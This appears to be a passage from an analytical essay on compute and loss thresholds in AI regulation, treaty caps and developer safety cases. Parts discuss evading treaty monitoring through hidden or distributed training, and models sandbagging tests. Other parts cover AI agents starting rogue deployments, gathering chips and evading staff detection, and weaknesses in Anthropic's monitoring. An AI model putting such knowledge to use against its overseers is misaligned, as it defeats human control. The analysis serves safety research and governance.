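David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In an October post, he attacked a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He granted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, he added that large companies could bear the cost of complying more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect the companies they were meant to restrain.

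Part of this objection no longer holds up well. EconoTimes reported that the proposed threshold was about a hundred times below the compute used for leading models, assuming those take roughly 10^27 FLOP. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic's disclosure showed that several models at or near the frontier had taken less than a tenth of that amount.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and smaller companies each year as computing gets cheaper, even if their models are far behind the frontier. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% efficiency, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. If operations per dollar keep growing by 30% a year, the same run will cost under $4 million in five years.

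Sacks and McCandlish are partly answering different questions. Sacks asks whether 10^25 FLOP still marks the frontier, and a threshold meant to mark the frontier should rise as budgets grow. McCandlish asks whether a model below 10^26 FLOP can be dangerous, which calls for a threshold that falls as methods improve. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. A revenue floor like SB 53's would address much of Sacks's concern without raising the threshold, but it would leave out a small company that trains a dangerous model.

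McCandlish said lawmakers should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, rather than rely on compute alone. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic gets more capability from each FLOP and would have more models just above 10^25 FLOP.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft from the other side, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as an attempt to turn proposals the company had been making for months into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and finds it inadequate. How the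 law treats models above the threshold may well matter more than where the threshold is set.

### A cap on training by treaty

A cap forbids training above a set amount of compute. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international agreement with such a cap. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and place runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to move to a monitored site.

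These are low numbers. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in 2024 took about three times the proposed cap.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make such a regime fail. A training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help build one that could, or be modified to do either. The claim about required compute must therefore also cover the ability to do AI research, because a model trained below the threshold that was very good at AI research would break the treaty's assumptions too.

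In the notation used earlier, the cap works only if $C^*(D)$ is above both 10^24 FLOP and the amount of computation a group could perform on chips hidden from inspectors. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s at 40% efficiency performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so it would take five years to reach even the cap.

Suppose that the least demanding dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP on the day the treaty begins. This is invented, and probably generous. Better methods would then bring it within reach after these times:

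| Requirement falls to | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap, 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| A year's work for one hidden cluster, 2 × 10^23 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| A year's work for ten linked hidden clusters, 2 × 10^24 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |

If clusters can't work together, the cap becomes too high to be safe before anyone can train a dangerous model in secret, and governments could respond by lowering it. If ten clusters can work together, secret training becomes possible first, and lowering the cap would not prevent it.

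Distributed training splits one run among clusters in different places. It takes the same amount of compute, or slightly more because the chips spend time exchanging data, but it removes the need for a large cluster that inspectors could find. According to Barnett, governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Monitoring smaller clusters makes tracking harder and more intrusive, and a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

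Scher and Thiergart suggest an additional safeguard for known data centers. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but keep the group's outside connections very slow. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently exchange the updates needed to train one model together with other groups.

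Inference scaling weakens the assumption that models below the cap are harmless. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might reach a dangerous level if its user lets it reason for long enough. At the rate found in Andy Jones's experiments with Hex, a developer could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute with about sixteen times as much inference compute. Barnett notes that very large amounts of inference might be possible only on clusters that inspectors already monitor, which would be a partial defense. Inspectors would then have to check what those clusters are doing, not just that they aren't training a model.

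Every rate in the table depends on research continuing as before. The treaty would restrict that research, which could greatly slow the fall in required compute. If restrictions cut the yearly fall from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.3, the requirement would take nearly 18 years instead of two to go from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. On these numbers, the limits on research matter more than the exact level of the cap. Barnett thinks some such limits are necessary for a pause to last more than a few months.

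Limits on research are also the hardest part to enforce, because ideas are easier to hide than chips, which inspectors can count. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible because few people can currently advance the frontier. This would be much less useful once AI systems can do the research themselves.

Progress that forces governments to lower the cap also makes verification harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records its work and lets inspectors check enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Inspectors would have to account for about 21% of its chip-hours to rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, and more than 99% to rule out one of 10^24.

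### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed limiting a result of training instead of an input. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the key passage, which gives a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning as an example of a milestone. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

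A cap on loss is attractive because it still holds when pretraining becomes more efficient, while a cap on compute weakens. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason.

A strict version of the limit assumes that a dangerous capability requires a loss below some value $L$, whatever a developer does after pretraining. The evidence is against this, at least for general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss although o3 was far more capable. A limit at that loss would have allowed both models.

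Kaplan calls Pachocki's article valuable and wants to work on shared measures. He agrees that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he objects to basing a limit on loss, and Lorica summarizes two of his objections. The first is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The second is that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

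The first of these worries me more, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever passes the checker, including tricks that its developers didn't intend. A limit that pushes companies from pretraining towards reinforcement learning could leave them with models that are equally capable but harder to trust.

A limit on loss can still slow progress without stopping it. This requires only the weaker premise that falling loss contributes a good part of the gains. At the rates Ivanov found for open-weight models, a capability ten ECI points away would take about 17 months to reach under the limit instead of nine. Ivanov is unsure that these rates would hold if a limit left companies only post-training and inference to improve their models.

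Companies would first have to agree on a measurement. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token without making the model any better at prediction. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text:

$$\text{loss per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\text{bytes per token}}$$

Suppose two equally good models each have a loss of 0.18 per byte. If one averages 4 bytes per token and the other averages 3, their losses per token are 0.72 and 0.54. A minimum of 0.70 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second. Setting the limit per byte and using a shared test set mostly removes this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could put together such a test set fairly easily.

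Cheating is harder to rule out, because a company could raise a model's measured prediction error, or loss, without reducing its abilities. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities return. They admit that the line between cheating and legitimate changes is unclear. A company might have good reasons to switch to a different training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, and the model's loss would then no longer be comparable.

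Another concern is overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Suppose a limit lasts a year, during which better methods make pretraining three times as efficient and a company's supply of chips grows fivefold. The company's first training run after the limit ends could have fifteen times the effective compute of its last run before the limit began. A rival that steals the unused methods could catch up even sooner.

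Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. Overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and companies might lift the limit gradually or never. They would much prefer to add a second limit on improvements to pretraining methods. They also expect that the proposal won't be enough on its own, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

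There may be little time to settle the details. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in a range whose upper end is 0.70. If developers set the first limit there, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the rate before 2026, but under five months at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for OpenAI since February.

### Revising the line as the requirement falls

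Any fixed line that depends on a compute requirement needs a margin for the progress that will happen before its next revision. If the requirement is now $C^*$ and falls by a factor of $r$ a year, and officials revise the line every $\tau$ years, it should be no higher than

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{C^*}{r^{\tau}}$$

Suppose a capability requires 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls tenfold a year. To keep covering the capability until the next revision, a legal threshold would have to be set at 10^25 FLOP if lawmakers revise it every year, and at 10^23 FLOP if they revise it every three years. The lower figure is roughly where the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. More frequent revision therefore lets lawmakers regulate far fewer developers.

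The EU can change its compute threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, which the legislature must then pass. Changing a treaty would be slower still if every party had to agree, so it might be better to include a schedule of falling caps in the original text and require agreement to suspend it.

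Better pretraining methods don't weaken a limit on loss, but better reinforcement learning does, so the parties would have to raise the minimum permitted loss over time to keep capability fixed. Each increase could make models that companies already sell violate the limit. Companies would resist that, and the most likely compromise is to exempt existing models and let anyone continue to train them.

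Regulators who use a threshold as a filter can correct it after a mistake. If a model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, the EU can designate it and lower the threshold for later models. A treaty can't rely on later corrections if the danger is catastrophic. Barnett points out that a model which took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, that the parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and that no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Lowering the cap after such a model exists would stop people from training another, but wouldn't remove the existing copies.

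## Using the claim in safety cases

A developer deciding whether to release a model can rely on a narrower claim than a treaty needs, because the developer only has to show that this one model is safe enough in a stated setting, and can test it first. The simplest safety case is an inability argument, which concludes that the model could not cause the harm even without any safeguards. Such arguments depend on claims about resources. Testers assume nobody will use much more compute or effort than they did, and developers may assume that a model acting without permission could not get enough chips to do serious damage.

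### The inability argument

Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of safety argument in 2024. A developer can argue that the model is unable to do harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would behave well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe (deference). If the inability argument holds, the other three matter much less.

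*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm and picks the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In one example, a person without technical skills uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

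The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack and measures how well non-experts and apprentices do on them with only a search engine. Finally, it tests the model and argues that the model's score is too low for it to raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support the conclusion. For example, a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. To handle kinds of attack that nobody can list in advance, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. That plan won't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

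A failed test shows only that the model didn't complete the task with the tokens, tools and effort the testers used. To conclude that a real user couldn't complete it either, the safety case needs a claim about how much inference compute and effort the task requires.

### How much compute and effort the testers use

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have seen only failures. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

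Other tests vary a lot in how much a bigger budget helps. The cyber figures below come from AISI and show the length of task, in human working time, that leading models complete 80% of the time. The other figures are average gains across six models, from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Increase in token budget | Result |
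|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points higher |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points higher |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points higher |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points higher |

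The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. But the cyber results are worrying for inability arguments, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that a person could finish in a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour and billions on tasks that take a week. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a serious attack is likely to be one of them.

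Testers can check whether a score has stopped rising by comparing the full budget $B$ with half of it:

$$g = \frac{\text{score}(B) - \text{score}(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

This gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million has a $g$ of about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if $g$ is below 1. By that standard, all ten models they examined on the short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores were lower bounds on what the models could do. A flat curve is better evidence of inability, but the model may have stopped improving because of poor tools or a badly designed test.

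These token budgets are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit. The blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes a later AISI figure of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range. At that price, a criminal with $10,000 could make about 118 attempts.

The number of attempts matters as much as the length of each one. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, but a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 118 independent attempts. A real attacker might not get that many, since failed attempts can alert the target. But attackers often find out whether an attempt worked, which can help them. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points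 when they did not.

Testers' effort is harder to measure than tokens. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work gains little, at least if the safety case covers sophisticated attackers. Even then, a government might get more out of the model by training it on a private collection of software flaws. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on successful examples can reveal some of the hidden ability, but it may miss abilities that the examples don't bring out.

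Some models are now too strong for the available tests to measure their limits. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. Based on the model's mistakes, past trends and a little information from Anthropic, METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment was reasonable, but it is weaker evidence of inability than a clear failure on a hard enough test. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

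### Margins between tests

Even a good test covers only the model as it was when tested. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, therefore required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply effective compute by another 3 to 10 each year, effective compute quadruples in about four to six months.

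Suppose a model fails a test, and its developer estimates that the dangerous capability would take at least $m$ times as much effective compute. Before the next test, effective compute grows by a factor of $g$, and users find tools and prompts worth another factor of $h$. The inability argument lasts until the next test only if

$$m > g \times h$$

If $g = 4$ and improvements after training are worth a factor of 5, the margin $m$ must exceed 20.

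Knowing $m$ is the hard part. A developer can extrapolate from weaker models' scores, but some abilities appear abruptly, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. The developer could also miss improvements like the one from GPT-4o to o1 if it measures effective compute by pretraining loss.

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger and now publishes risk reports, each covering the models it had on a stated date. Its policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

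The third version of the policy also changed what happens when the evidence is inadequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this version abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

A report with a fixed date catches improvements that a compute trigger would miss, but it goes out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered models as of July 15. By October 20, when METR published a review of part of it, effective compute would have grown two- to threefold at the rates above. A developer can try to cover later models in advance, but the scope it specifies needs its own margin. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued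 that its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

### Resource limits on a model acting without permission

A safety case may also claim that a model acting on its own could not gather enough chips to run many copies of itself or train a successor. Suppose the harm requires $A$ FLOP, the model can reach chips that perform $R$ FLOP per second, and people stop it after $T$ seconds. The claim holds if

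$$R \times T < A$$

The developer therefore needs evidence about the amount needed, the model's access to chips, and how soon somebody would notice.

The safety case has to use the amount of compute or data needed when starting from existing models rather than from scratch, because the model already has its own parameters. Running copies of the model takes no training compute and far fewer chips than training did.

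Hardware that can run many copies of a model may be far too slow to train one. A model whose parameters fill a terabyte, with 250 billion of them active for each token, would fit on 16 H100s. If the chips reach 20% of their peak speed, they can generate about 6,400 tokens per second, enough for 128 copies at 50 tokens per second each. The working memory needed for long tasks would lower the number of copies, perhaps to a few dozen. At 40% efficiency, the same 16 chips would take about 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A safety case could therefore be right that the model can't train a successor from scratch but badly wrong about how many copies it could run.

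**Access.** The developer needs an inventory of the chips the model could use without a person's approval, and a test in which skilled staff try to get past the limits. It also has to consider chips elsewhere, because after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, it can't assume that a model will stay on the machines it was assigned.

Written rules are weak evidence that people would notice in time. Staged incidents are stronger evidence if the people on duty don't know about them in advance and the incidents include small jobs. Small jobs matter because 50 chips running for 120 days can do as much work as 1,000 chips running for six days, and may be much harder to spot.

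The evidence from inside the companies is only partly reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected them to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could withdraw silently and remove non-public information, which weakens the exercise as an independent check.

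A limit on extra chips also doesn't prevent harm that a model can do with the compute it already has, such as secretly sabotaging the research it was asked to help with.

### A short safety case worked in full

Developers rarely set out their reasoning in a form that outsiders can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A claim with numbers might look like this, for an invented model called X:

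> For the next three months, if X acts without permission inside its developer's data center, it cannot raise its own ECI by ten points before staff stop it.

The case assumes that X has all the necessary skills, so it depends entirely on resources. It applies to one version of X, on H100 chips, with its parameters still secure. The developer makes each premise less favorable than its measurements suggest:

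| Premise | Evidence | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Two expert teams start from X and search for the cheapest way to add ten points | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Access | Staff try to start jobs using X's accounts | 500 chips | 1,000 chips |
| Notice | 60 staged incidents of different sizes | At most 3 days for 500 chips | 6 days for 1,000 chips |

No job in the staged incidents used more than 1,500 chip-days (500 chips for three days), though some smaller jobs ran for longer. At 40% efficiency, 1,000 chips can perform about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP in six days. The safety margin is 3.9, the ratio of the assumed requirement to that figure.

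The margin shrinks as methods improve. It would be gone in seven months if the requirement fell tenfold a year, and in four months if it fell 60-fold a year. The higher rate is the right one to plan for here because X can build on an existing model. At that rate, the margin would fall to a factor of 1.4 after three months, so the developer sets the expiry date at three months.

Some events should reopen the case sooner:

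- Anyone improves a comparable model by ten points with less than 8 × 10^23 FLOP.
- The developer updates X, even without changing its name. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a cyber range that no model had finished before.
- X gets access to more than 1,000 chips, or to faster ones. Chips four times as fast would use up the whole margin.
- An unauthorized job, real or staged, uses more chip-days than the case allows.
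- Somebody steals X's parameters, which would make the developer's own limits on chips and monitoring irrelevant.

The weakest premise is that the developer would notice an incident. Detecting all sixty staged incidents is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%, and a model that chose when to act might evade detection better than the staff who imitated it. For a catastrophic harm, the developer would need further safeguards.

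The conclusion is also narrow, because the case provides no evidence that copies of X would be harmless. If X is the same size as the model in the earlier example, 1,000 chips could run about 8,000 copies of it for six days.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as skill at acting unnoticed. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. If all three claims were well supported, the overall conclusion could still hold even if one of them turned out to be wrong.

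In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

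The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's review.

METR's agreement therefore depends mostly on an inability argument, which weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, this time from automated research. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. To reach the same conclusion about the newer Claude Fable 5.2, METR would need new evidence that the model's capabilities are still too limited, or much better evidence about its alignment and Anthropic's monitoring.
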